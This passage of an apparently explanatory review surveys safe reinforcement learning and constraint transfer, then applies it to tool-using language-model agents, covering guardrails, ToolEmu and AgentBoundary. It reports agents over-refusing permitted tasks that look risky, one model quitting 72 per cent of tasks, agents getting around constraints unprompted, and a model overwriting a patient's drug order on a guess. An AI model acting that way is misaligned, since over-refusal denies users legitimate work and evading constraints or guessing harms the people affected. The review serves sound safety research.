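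Further experience does not correct these false alarms either. If the robot steps on every permitted tile ten times, it collects 50 records of heat damage and 650 safe records, all from grey tiles, so it learns nothing new about red ones. If colour is still the critic's only input, further training moves its score for grey towards 0.07. With a threshold of 0.05, it would then block the whole floor. The overcautious hand in the experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues had a related problem, since it could not gather evidence that a grip was safe if the critic rejected that grip.

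A missed danger can go unnoticed as long as the agent has no reason to go near it. Suppose the five hot grey tiles are in one corner of the floor. A robot that makes deliveries to the opposite corner may never touch them, so its violation count stays at zero. If its next delivery is to the dangerous corner, it can walk onto the tiles because the critic doesn't mark them as dangerous. The spurious walls that Kim and colleagues found in their maze were equally hard to detect from the source task alone, because they blocked only routes to other goals.

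An agent can also record zero violations by not attempting the task. In experiments by Lindner and colleagues, a car stood still when their method found no driving policy inside the permitted set. They attribute these failures partly to their optimiser, which relied on random exploration to find a first acceptable policy, so a stationary car doesn't prove that the constraint forbids every useful route. With about 200 demonstrations, the method found policies with high rewards.

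In a simulator, researchers can measure false alarms and missed dangers directly by placing the agent in states it would normally avoid and comparing the learned constraint with the true one. On a physical robot, the same test could cause the harm the constraint is meant to prevent.

### Choosing a confidence level

Subramanian and colleagues' confidence-aware method mainly reduces missed dangers. It represents its uncertainty about how safe a route is as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. If the distribution's two parameters are 4 and 1, the average safety is 0.8. At 90 per cent confidence, the method uses 0.56, because the true value has a 90 per cent chance of being at least that high. At 50 per cent confidence, it would use 0.84. If more demonstrations raise the parameters to 40 and 10, the average stays at 0.8, but the 90 per cent value rises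 to about 0.73 and the constraint becomes less strict.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated walking robot with 150 demonstrations. Raising the confidence level from 30 to 90 per cent reduced both violations and reward. In another test, they kept the level at 80 per cent and increased the demonstrations from 100 to 300. Reward rose, and the violation rate still ended below 20 per cent. More data can therefore reduce false alarms while keeping the chosen level of caution.

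At 70 per cent confidence, violation rates fell below 30 per cent on four of five simulated robots. The exception was a pendulum that was hard for every method. Subramanian and colleagues present these rates as agreeing with the chosen confidence level, but that level means a 30 per cent chance that the constraint is too loose, not a violation on 30 per cent of trips. If the constraint is too loose, it could lead to a violation on every trip.

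The confidence level also depends on the source data. A thousand demonstrations on the training floor would make the method very confident that red tiles are forbidden and grey ones allowed. But they would provide no evidence about whether colour or heat is the reason, so the high confidence would be misleading on the target floor.

### Combining counterfactuals with optimality

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* uses two kinds of evidence that tend to produce opposite errors. The first is the counterfactuals described earlier, which are simulated changes to the expert's actions that would have earned more reward. The second is a set of optimality conditions. If an expert stops at x = −3 even though going further would earn more reward, the method infers that a constraint there prevented the expert from continuing.

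The paper tested each kind of evidence alone on five simulated robot tasks. Ranking accuracy in the table is the chance that the learned score rates a random forbidden state as more dangerous than a random permitted one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column compares the shares of recorded steps that the learned and true constraints permit. Both figures are averages over the tasks.

| Evidence used | Ranking accuracy | Average gap in share permitted |
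|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals only | 0.778 | 53 percentage points |
| Optimality only | 0.564 | 23 percentage points |
| Both | 0.749 | 12 percentage points |

Counterfactuals alone ranked danger best but rejected every recorded step in all five tasks. The scores were informative, but the threshold was badly placed. Optimality alone was too permissive in four tasks and ranked states little better than chance in most of them. Adding optimality to the counterfactuals slightly reduced ranking accuracy but placed the threshold much better. The combined constraint still permitted less than the true one in every task.

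With counterfactuals alone, a simulated cheetah had no violations, but its return was −3 because it hardly moved. With both kinds of evidence, its return was 2,338, but it violated the constraint on about 54 of every 1,000 steps because fixing the false alarms brought back some missed dangers. For an ant with a speed limit, however, combining the evidence reduced violations from 16.6 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps and raised return from 246 to 1,130.

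Across the five tasks, the combined method had 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than the main competing method, but it earned less reward in three of them.

In at least 92 per cent of the counterfactuals, the simulated stretches that the method selected, the robot broke the constraint at some point. But the method selects only changes that raise the reward in the source task. A hot tile that lies on no shortcut produces no counterfactual, so the learned constraint may miss it when a new reward leads the robot there. The experiments did not test this, because they used each constraint in the task where the method had learned it.

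### Detecting unfamiliar states

A critic can also treat unfamiliarity itself as a warning. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, developed a filter of this kind, called UNISafe. It uses a world model to predict the results of actions, and several extra networks that make the same prediction independently. The networks tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. The filter gives each predicted state a safety margin of

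min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}

where ℓ is negative for known failures, u is the disagreement, ε is the highest disagreement allowed and κ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose ℓ is 0.5, ε is 1, u is 1.2 and κ is 1. The known hazards look comfortably far away, but the margin is −0.2, so the filter counts the state as a failure. It then works out which states lead there unavoidably, so that the robot can turn back in time.

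When a world model had no data on a car entering a forbidden region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place that was well covered by its training data. Checking only whether the predicted state looks familiar would miss this error, so Seo and colleagues measure how much several networks' predictions of an action's effect differ.

They tested the filter on a simulated car whose 1,000 training runs had never entered the forbidden zones. They set ε by conformal prediction, using familiar runs held back from training, and then moved it in both directions:

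| Disagreement allowed | Safe states blocked | Unsafe states missed |
|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 7% | 5% |
| Raised by 0.3 | 2% | 57% |
| Lowered by 0.3 | 15% | 4% |

The calibration limits how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, but not how often it misses dangers, because nobody has examples of the unfamiliar situations to calibrate with.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. An ordinary safety filter, which recognised only known failures, reduced the failure rate from 41 to 30 per cent, and UNISafe reduced it to 20 per cent. Compared with the ordinary filter, UNISafe left more attempts unfinished (8 per cent, up from 1) and replaced a larger share of actions (38 per cent, up from 7), but the success rate rose from 68 to 72 per cent.

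A version of the filter that did not separate lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness was more cautious. It failed in only 18 per cent of attempts but left 28 per cent unfinished. It succeeded in 54 per cent, compared with 58 per cent with no filter.

Detecting unfamiliar states can help with missing data and with new hazards that look or behave differently from anything in the training data, but it cannot distinguish harmless unfamiliar states from dangerous ones. If the target floor had ten blue tiles and only one was hot, blocking them all would prevent one missed danger but cause nine false alarms. The method would also help little with the hot grey tiles if the robot sensed only colour, because grey is familiar. With a temperature sensor, the combination of grey and hot would be new, and the method might detect it.

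### Measurements of negative transfer

*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) defines negative transfer as source knowledge impairing performance on the target task. Measuring it requires comparing the agent with one that learns the target task without that knowledge. Few papers in safe reinforcement learning measure it directly, and many compare their method mainly with other transfer methods.

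Some of the most useful figures come from Huang and colleagues' simulated lane-changing task in medium traffic, where driving too close to other vehicles counts as cost.

| Agent | Reward | Cost | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 42.5 | 0.68 | 5% |
| From scratch, soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier | 43.6 | 1.69 | 8% |
| Source policy, unchanged | 30.4 | 0.25 | 1% |
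| Source policy, fine-tuned | 44.6 | 0.84 | 3% |
| Student with fixed teacher intervention | 37.3 | 0.75 | 39% |
| Student with the full method | 47.3 | 0.11 | 1% |

Whether fine-tuning counts as negative transfer depends on which agent it is compared with. The fine-tuned agent had a higher cost than the PPO agent but crashed less, and it did better than the soft actor-critic agent on all three measures. The comparison with the soft actor-critic agent is probably fairer, since the source policy also came from soft actor-critic training.

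The student with fixed teacher intervention is a clearer case, because it crashed far more often than either agent that learned from scratch and earned less reward. Its cost looks unremarkable, perhaps because a crash ends the episode and stops cost from building up. The same teacher was very helpful in the full method, which adapted the interventions and gave less weight to teacher actions that did not suit the student.

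The unchanged source policy crashed as rarely as the best student, but it had a higher cost and earned 36 per cent less reward. Some of that loss arose because the source policy had learned only to keep moving, not which lane to reach, so excessive caution does not explain all of it.

In the transfer tests from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, described earlier, constraints from two of the three methods left the new robots with less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) instead reports gains in both reward and safety in a grid world and two robot simulations. Its method transfers policies between tasks with different objectives and adjusts them to the target task's cost limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

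## Why safe behaviour can generalise less well than task execution

Most of the transfer errors described so far have causes that better training might remove, such as misleading features or missing data. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) ask in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* whether a gap would remain even after ideal training. They start from evidence that agents often learn to carry out new tasks without learning to do so safely. They argue that this is partly because the mapping from a task to the safe way of doing it is more complicated than the mapping from a task to the most direct way.

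Suppose a drone is flying to a target 4 m ahead, and a forbidden cube 0.8 m wide is centred halfway along the path. If the target moves from 1 cm left of the centre line to 1 cm right of it, the direct course turns by only 0.3 degrees, but the shortest safe course switches to the other side of the cube and turns by 28 degrees. If a network has learned both safe courses and blends them for a target in between, the drone will fly into the cube. The cube hasn't moved, so a constraint learned for the first target would still be right for the second.

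### Ordinary and robust controllers

The theory in the paper concerns disturbances, not forbidden places. Slutzky and colleagues analyse a linear system, in which the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

where x is the state, u the action and w a disturbance. The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, so the agent loses reward for straying from zero and for acting forcefully. The matrices A, B, D and R are fixed. The task is the matrix Q, which sets how much each kind of deviation matters, so a new task changes only the reward.

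Heating a room is a one-dimensional example. Let x be how many degrees too warm the room is, u the heating in the next hour (negative for cooling), and w the effect of a draught. If a is 0.3, a room that is 1 degree too warm will be 0.3 degrees too warm an hour later without any heating or cooling. If b is 0.5, each unit of heating adds half a degree. With r set to 1, the task is a single number q, the importance of comfort relative to energy.

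The ordinary controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, gets the highest average reward when the draughts are random and average zero. The robust controller gets the highest reward in the worst case, when an opponent can choose any draughts whose squares sum to no more than a fixed limit. Control theorists call this H∞-robustness. A steady draught of one degree an hour pushes an unheated room 1.43 degrees off target, while one that alternates between hot and cold pushes it 0.77 degrees. An opponent would therefore choose the steady draught, and the robust controller has to act more forcefully to counter it.

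Both controllers set u = kx, and only the number k depends on the task:

| Importance of comfort, q | Ordinary k | Robust k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.031 | −0.143 |
| 0.3 | −0.045 | −0.214 |
| 0.9 | −0.117 | −0.600 |
| 1.0 | −0.127 | −0.600 |

The robust k is −bq/(r(1 − a)) until q reaches 0.84. For larger q, it stays at −a/b, which is just enough to cancel the whole deviation within an hour.

### How sharply the right controller changes

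The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the change in the right controller to the change in the task. For the room, it is the steepest slope of k against q, which is 0.16 for the ordinary controller and 0.71 for the robust one.

A large constant makes it harder to generalise from a limited set of tasks. Suppose an agent faces a new task and uses the controller it learned for the most similar old one. If the two values of q differ by 0.1, k could be wrong by up to 0.016 for the ordinary controller and 0.071 for the robust one. To make the robust controller's maximum error as small as the ordinary controller's, the agent would need about 4.3 times as many training tasks. If each task were described by three numbers instead of one, it would need about 80 times as many.

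Neural networks usually do better than copying the nearest example would. Slutzky and colleagues take the link between the constant and generalisation from earlier learning theory, and acknowledge that the constant is only a proxy for what they want to measure.

In the room example, the constant can mislead in two ways. First, part of the difference is due only to scale. Between q = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the robust k grows by 50 per cent and the ordinary k by 46 per cent, so they change almost equally relative to their size. Second, the constant reflects only the steepest part of the curve. Above q = 0.84, the robust controller doesn't change at all, so it is easier to learn than the ordinary one in that range.

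### The theorem

Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(robust) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(ordinary)

where Lip is the Lipschitz constant and ‖A‖ is the most that the matrix A can stretch a vector. The alignment factor α lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if a single direction of the system combines the slowest natural recovery, the strongest effect of the controls and the cheapest actions.

The theorem assumes the system returns to zero quickly enough without control. For the room, this means a must be below about 0.36. The theorem also assumes that the fixed matrices are symmetric and commute, so the system splits into independent one-dimensional problems. Finally, it places a technical condition on the direction that determines α.

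The proof compares a lower limit for the robust controller with an upper limit for the ordinary one. In a system that splits up in this way, the worst-case loss depends only on the most vulnerable direction. The proof uses a task in which one direction is clearly the most vulnerable, so the robust controller must follow the one-dimensional formula in that direction, which gives a slope of b/(r(1 − a)). The ordinary controller comes from a Riccati equation, which can be solved by repeating one calculation until the answer settles. Under the natural-recovery assumption, each repetition more than halves the remaining error, which limits how much the answer can change with the task.

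In one dimension α is 1, so with b = 0.5 and r = 1 the factor in the theorem is 1/(3a). The one-dimensional formulas also give the exact ratio of the two Lipschitz constants, which is (1 + a)/a:

| a | Factor in the theorem | Factor before the last simplification | Exact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 21 |
| 0.30 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

At a = 0.35, the theorem guarantees only that the robust constant is at least 0.95 times the ordinary one, so it doesn't show that safety makes the controller more sensitive. The bound is too weak here because the last step of the proof drops a factor of 1/(1 − a) to simplify the formula. Restoring that factor isn't always enough. With b = 1 and a = 0.25, the guaranteed ratio is still only 0.89, although the exact ratio is 5. In one dimension, the exact ratio is always above 2. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that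 their bound does not always separate the two cases and leave a stronger version to future work.

The factor grows without limit as a approaches zero, because the ordinary task requires less and less control. When a falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the steepest slope of the ordinary controller falls from 0.16 to 0.025, while that of the robust controller falls from 0.71 to 0.53. A very large factor can therefore mean that the ordinary task has become trivial, rather than that the safe task has become hard.

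Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the ratio for random systems with four and eight dimensions, using thousands of sampled tasks for each system. The ratio was consistently above 1, even in systems that did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Learning the controllers from examples

They then trained neural networks to imitate each controller in ten-dimensional systems. In one experiment, the network trained on 64,000 tasks and had to produce the whole controller from a task. In the other, it trained on 800 tasks with 400 states each and had to produce the right action from a task and a state. The error is the squared difference between the network's output and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's output and multiplied by 10,000, so an error of 100 means the network is typically off by about 10 per cent.

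| What the network learned | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole controller | Robust | 1.2 | 1,266 |
| Whole controller | Ordinary | 13.2 | 14 |
| Single actions | Robust | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Single actions | Ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |

For the whole controller, the typical error on unseen tasks was about 36 per cent with the robust teacher and 4 per cent with the ordinary one. These errors are relative to the size of the teacher's output, so the robust controller's greater force can't explain the gap. A poor fit in training can't explain it either, because the network matched the robust teacher more closely than the ordinary one on the training tasks.

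Some of the gap may come from the choice of robust teacher. When the system has several dimensions, different controllers can be equally good in the worst case, because only the most vulnerable direction determines the worst-case loss. Slutzky and colleagues always use the controller that a standard equation produces, but another equally robust one might change more smoothly from task to task. They also search numerically for the strongest achievable robustness, and small errors in that search could make the teacher look more erratic than it is. The theorem avoids both problems because its proof uses only exact formulas and a direction with a single best controller. A designer could also accept slightly weaker robustness, which would bring the equation's controller closer to the ordinary one.

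### A drone among forbidden cubes

The second set of experiments tested forbidden states, which the theorem does not cover. A simulated drone had two seconds to fly to a target in a space with 25 randomly placed forbidden cubes. One teacher flew to the target and ignored the cubes, and the other avoided them. A student network learned from each teacher's flights to 30 targets and was then tested on ten others. The errors are in the same units as before:

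| Teacher | Error on seen targets | Error on unseen targets |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the cubes | 0.61 | 141.74 |
| Ignores the cubes | 0.35 | 22.90 |

On unseen targets, the student's rotor commands were typically off by about 12 per cent when it learned from the safe teacher and 5 per cent when it learned from the unsafe one. Slutzky and colleagues report the same pattern for a teacher trained to withstand gusts with a force of up to 20 per cent of the drone's weight.

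The student's errors may come from missing information or from a complex relationship between targets and safe routes, and the experiment does not separate the two. The student receives its own state and the position of the target, but not the positions of the cubes, so it has to infer them from the teacher's detours, much as in constraint inference. A cube that blocks the way only to an unseen target affects none of the training flights, so no student could know about it, however simple the relationship between targets and safe routes. Giving the student the positions of the cubes would help show how much of the error comes from this missing information.

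It is also unclear how dangerous the errors were. The test feeds states from the teacher's flights to the student and compares the student's commands with the teacher's. The student does not fly the drone, so there are no collisions to count. In the example at the start of this section, a student that passes the cube on the left when the teacher passes on the right makes a large imitation error but does no harm. A much smaller error close to a corner could cause a crash. Slutzky and colleagues chose imitation error because safety requirements can change the attainable reward, which would make comparing rewards misleading. But counting collisions would have measured safety more directly.

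### A language model that keeps customer records

In the third set of experiments, an agent had to create and update records in customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to track clients and sales. The student was LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters, and the teacher was the much more capable GPT-5.2. The safe teacher's instructions included seven rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal information and giving a warning before entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits. The unsafe teacher's instructions contained only the task.

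The student trained on 24 kinds of task and was tested on six others. It never saw the rules and had to learn them from the safe teacher's actions. The error here is the percentage of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's:

| Teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Has no safety rules | 15.77 | 16.93 |

Error rose by 9.5 percentage points on unseen tasks with the safe teacher and by 1.2 points with the unsafe one. The difference between the teachers on unseen tasks is larger than the variation between the eight runs.

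This result seems harder to explain by a complicated relationship between task and safe behaviour. A phone number needs ten digits whichever record the agent is filling in, so the small student model could apply this rule to any task if it had learned it. It may instead have learned when to warn for only the forms it had practised on.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. Warnings are free-text messages, and a correct warning in slightly different words counts as an error. Over the same 270 task instances, the safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher took 2,349. The extra actions, about 12 per cent of the safe teacher's total, came from following the rules. If the student gave most of these warnings in unseen tasks but worded them differently, that alone could account for the extra 8.3 points. The benchmark includes programs that check whether an agent has followed each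 rule, but the published results for the student count only mismatched actions, so they don't show how many warnings it left out.

### Other ways to make an agent safe

All three sets of experiments used imitation, and Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that agents can also learn safety by interacting with an environment. MOSAIC, the method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trains language-model agents by reinforcement learning on comparisons between pairs of action sequences. It reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50 per cent on benchmarks unlike its training data. This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns how sensitive the right behaviour is to the task and does not rule out progress. But it means that a gap measured with one small model trained by imitation may not appear with every training method.

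An agent can also work out its safe behaviour when it receives the task. In the heated room, a short formula gives the robust controller for any q, so an agent that knows the formula doesn't have to generalise from examples. A drone that knows where the cubes are can likewise plan a route to any target. Many of the methods in earlier sections similarly carry over a constraint or risk estimate and learn a new policy for the target task. The findings of Slutzky and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence against reusing safe behaviour than against reusing a constraint, although their study did not compare the two.

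*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) adds a separate safety monitor to a robot policy learned by imitation. The monitor allows the policy's action while the action's predicted safety value is positive, and adjusts the action when that value approaches zero. Because the monitor's criteria do not depend on the task, the policy does not have to learn a different safe response for every new goal. The monitor still has to predict danger correctly in states that the new goal makes common, which is the coverage problem that SQRL's critic had.

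Slutzky and colleagues conclude that developers should test safety on unseen tasks separately from the ability to complete them. In support of this, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government AI safety institutes, tested three agents and found that agents that completed a task had often mishandled data along the way. Slutzky and colleagues also doubt that more training on a limited set of tasks will be enough for safe behaviour to generalise, and suggest learning representations of tasks and safety that simplify the relationship between them. For the drone, that might mean describing a target by the cubes in the way as well as by its coordinates.

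## What the results imply for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a hospital's records. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated robots, so its relevance to language-model agents depends on how closely their problem resembles the robots' problem.

### Matching the parts

| Part | Simulated robot | Language-model agent | Match |
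|---|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds | Files, accounts, messages and permissions, many of them hidden from the agent | Partial |
| Action | Motor command | Tool call | Close |
| Dynamics | Physics | What each tool does to files and accounts | Close, but tools change more often |
| Cost label | The simulator reports a collision | A person or another model judges the run | Weak |
| Safety critic | Network that scores an action's risk | Guardrail that rates a tool call before it runs | Close |
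| Demonstration | An expert's route | A recorded safe run, or two runs with the better one marked | Close |

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, write the agent's problem almost exactly as a CMDP:

maximise E[S] over authorised tasks, subject to E[U] ≤ ε over all tasks

S is 1 if the agent completes the task correctly. U is 1 if it attempts or causes a forbidden side effect at any point. The limit ε therefore caps the share of runs with a violation, and leaking one file counts as much as leaking a hundred. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, instead subtracts λ times a cost from the reward, and this cost can combine risk with delay and fees. Ray and colleagues objected to this kind of fixed penalty. It lets an agent offset a data leak with less delay or lower fees.

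The guardrail in *ToolSafe* (2026) labels a proposed tool call using the user's request, the history of the run and, if available, the tool's documentation. SQRL's critic uses only a state and an action. Access to documentation gives a guardrail at least some information about a tool that is new to it.

The cost label is the weakest match between safe reinforcement learning and language-model agents. In SQRL's tasks, a failure produces a label and ends the episode, but a harmful tool call often returns a success message. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives an example from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's run. A user asked for a patient's dose of a diabetes drug to be increased but didn't say by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing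 order, and the tool reported success. The evaluator scored the run 1 out of 3 for safety only because it had a list of the task's risks. A critic trained on the tool's replies would have learned that guessing was safe.

A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about harm before its first task, and a designer can give it a rule in words. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to quit a task if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Across ToolEmu's 36 sets of tools, this instruction raised safety by an average of 0.40 points on a scale from 0 to 3, without further training. Telling the models only that they could quit raised it by 0.17. The full instruction raised safety by 0.64 points in proprietary models but only about 0.15 in open-weight ones. Llama 3.1 8B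 never quit and became slightly less safe.

Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average, even though Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of its tasks. This figure may understate how much less helpful the agents became. Plaut found that ToolEmu's original helpfulness instructions largely measure whether the agent completed the task safely. If Bonagiri and colleagues used those instructions, an agent that would have handled a task unsafely would have scored low anyway, so quitting would have reduced its score only slightly.

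### Coverage: from conversation to tools

SQRL's guarantee requires training data that cover the states and actions of the new task. If the same holds for language models, a model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation will be less careful with tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues this because much alignment training compares two text answers to one short prompt, while an agent receives different inputs, produces different outputs and interacts with its surroundings over many steps. According to the paper, the size of the resulting gap is still unclear.

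Tests mostly support the prediction. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu (2026) tested models in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios, with and without tools, keeping the prompts and policies the same. Yu identifies access to tools as a primary driver of violations. Some agents found ways around the constraints without being prompted to.

All 19 open-weight models in Plaut's study also scored poorly for safety on ToolEmu, between 1.2 and 1.8 out of 3 according to one evaluator. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. GPT-5 scored 2.6, so not all language models share this weakness. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5 did better because of safety training with tools or because it is generally more capable.

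### Dynamics: what the tools do

A safety critic's risk estimates depend on the dynamics of its source task. For a language-model agent, those dynamics change whenever its tools change. A delete command may move files to a recycle bin on one computer and erase them on another, so a risk score learned on the first would be too low on the second. Constraints inferred from demonstrations should have the same weakness, because they reflect the dynamics of the demonstrator's environment. An expert with nightly backups can delete files freely, and a rule inferred from that expert would be too permissive for an agent without backups.

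Some guardrails use a world model to predict the consequences of a tool call. *SafePred* (2026) describes one for computer-using agents. Open-weight models without extra training had too little knowledge of how the computer would respond, and often classed reasonable exploration as high risk. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's predictions improved its results significantly. *DreamGuard* (2026), which keeps a running estimate of risk, scored 96.3 per cent on one benchmark's measure of whether it intervened before the first hazardous action.

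*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the guardrails sometimes reduced task completion. This is consistent with risk estimates depending on an environment's dynamics, but other differences between the environments could also explain it. A direct test would keep the task and the definition of harm fixed, change what one tool does, and count the guardrail's false alarms and missed dangers before and after the change.

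### Forgetting: the ToolEmu experiment

The robot arm that had learned to keep a mug upright became less careful about it after training on other tasks. By the same reasoning, a language model trained for safety and then for helpfulness should become less cautious. Earlier studies of chat models found this pattern, sometimes even when the training data was harmless. Plaut expected to find it in models that use tools too, but did not.

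Plaut collected 3,888 runs by having 27 models attempt all 144 ToolEmu tasks. Two evaluator models scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Any two runs on the same task that differed by at least two points became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes a model more likely to produce the better run and less likely to produce the worse one, while limiting how far it departs from the original model.

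Plaut trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 72 of the tasks and tried five training schedules: safety only, helpfulness only, safety then helpfulness, helpfulness then safety, and both together. The models then attempted the other 72 tasks. Plaut always scored these attempts with a different evaluator from the one whose scores had produced the training pairs. Plaut repeated the procedure with three random splits of the tasks.

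Safety training greatly improved safety on the test tasks. Plaut measured how much of the improvement survived later helpfulness training as

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

For instance, if safety training alone gives a score of 2.4, helpfulness training alone gives 1.4, and safety followed by helpfulness gives 2.2, then 80 per cent of the gain from safety training has persisted. The table shows the averages over the four models, with the lowest and highest model values in brackets. A lower β lets training change the model more.

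| Setting | Safety gain kept after helpfulness training | Helpfulness gain kept after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 84% (76 to 93) | 11% (−12 to 40) |
| β = 0.1 | 84% (64 to 105) | 4% (−21 to 27) |

Most of the safety gain therefore survived later helpfulness training, while most of the helpfulness gain disappeared after later safety training. Models trained for helpfulness and then for safety ended up much like those trained for safety alone. Plaut suggests that safe behaviour on these tasks may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness, so later helpfulness training would change it little. Plaut doubts, but has not ruled out, the alternative explanation that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

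The experiment is also an easier test of forgetting than the robots faced. The delivery robot in the earlier example forgot about stairs because its new floor had none. In this experiment, both rounds of training used the same 72 tasks, so the data always included situations that required caution. Helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated across the recorded runs (R² = 0.01), so the helpfulness pairs did little to directly favor unsafe behavior. Months of training on tasks without such risks might erase more of what the models learned about safety.

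Persistence did not remove the conflict between safety and helpfulness. Changes in the two were negatively correlated across all the training schedules (linear fit, R² = 0.77), and the result of training on both together fell on the same line. Some models in the training data did well on both, including GPT-5.1, which scored 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness. The combined training had far fewer pairs to learn from, which may be why it did not achieve this.

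Plaut's test tasks were new, but most of them probably used tools that also appeared in training. If each of the 36 sets of tools appeared in four tasks, about 88 per cent of the test tasks would share their tools with at least one training task. A language model also simulated every tool in both the training and test tasks. The study therefore gives evidence that safety training carries over to new requests, but it does not test an unfamiliar environment or real software. Plaut also notes that it covers only one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models.

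### Overcaution when a permitted task looks risky

On the factory floor described earlier, a critic that judged tiles by colour blocked cold red tiles and missed hot grey ones. An agent making the same kind of error would refuse authorised work that looks risky and carry out forbidden work that looks routine. *AgentBoundary* tests for this with groups of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow. Each group contains a plainly harmless task, a plainly harmful one, a permitted one that looks risky, and a forbidden one that looks routine.

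On 1,000 of these groups, GPT-5.5 acted safely in 99.5 per cent of the routine-looking forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7 per cent of the risky-looking permitted ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9 and 40.4 per cent. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B made the opposite error, acting safely in only 66.4 per cent of the forbidden tasks but completing 90.2 per cent of the permitted ones. GPT-5.5 still makes many false alarms, but it must use evidence other than appearance, because a model that judged by appearance alone would have missed the routine-looking dangers.

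Yang, Mi and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to rewrite an agent's reasoning just before each action. Its training data came from different groups of tasks. They compared it with the same model before training and with GuardAgent, an earlier method that writes code to check each tool call. The results for GPT-5.5 were:

| Added component | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Safety on routine-looking forbidden tasks |
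|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% | 99.9% |
| Untrained rewriter | 46.7% | 87.6% |
| Trained rewriter | 57.8% | 99.5% |

GuardAgent and the untrained rewriter each improved either safety or completion but worsened the other. The trained rewriter doubled completion without reducing safety on the forbidden tasks that looked routine. However, it lowered GPT-5.5's overall safety across the four kinds of task from 99.4 to 95.5 per cent, so it made the model less safe on other tasks.

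Across ten agents, the trained rewriter raised completion of permitted tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on forbidden tasks by 5.4 points. This is good evidence that a learned safety component can transfer to new tasks and between agents. But the training tasks followed the same design as the test tasks, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer to other kinds of danger.

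### Rules learned from labelled runs

Designers can also transfer safety knowledge as explicit rules, which people can inspect and edit. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and refines them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Each rule combines predicates, or yes-or-no tests, such as "makes a network call".

In the worked example, a rule flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that fetch software packages, so the program adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that uses another program to send out stolen passwords, so the program adds a second condition, which flags any run that reads credentials and contacts an outside host. To find such changes, it uses inductive logic programming, which looks for the simplest combination of predicates that separates the missed dangers from the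 false alarms. It keeps a change only if the rules perform better on the labelled runs.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 191 runs by agents that write code and 100 by simulated household robots. The experts' rules had opposite faults in the two settings:

| Setting | Expert rules: false alarms / missed dangers | AutoSpec: false alarms / missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 31 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
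| Household robot | 0 / 35 | 4 / 3 |

Ma and colleagues describe these as results on held-out runs, but the household counts include all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, some of which must have been used for learning. A separate experiment measures transfer better. The program learned from 70 per cent of the tasks and then classified the rest. Its performance was measured by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of dangers caught). On the new tasks it scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the household robot, compared with 0.973 and 0.889 on the tasks it had learned from. The household test had only about 30 runs, so a few errors could change its score considerably.

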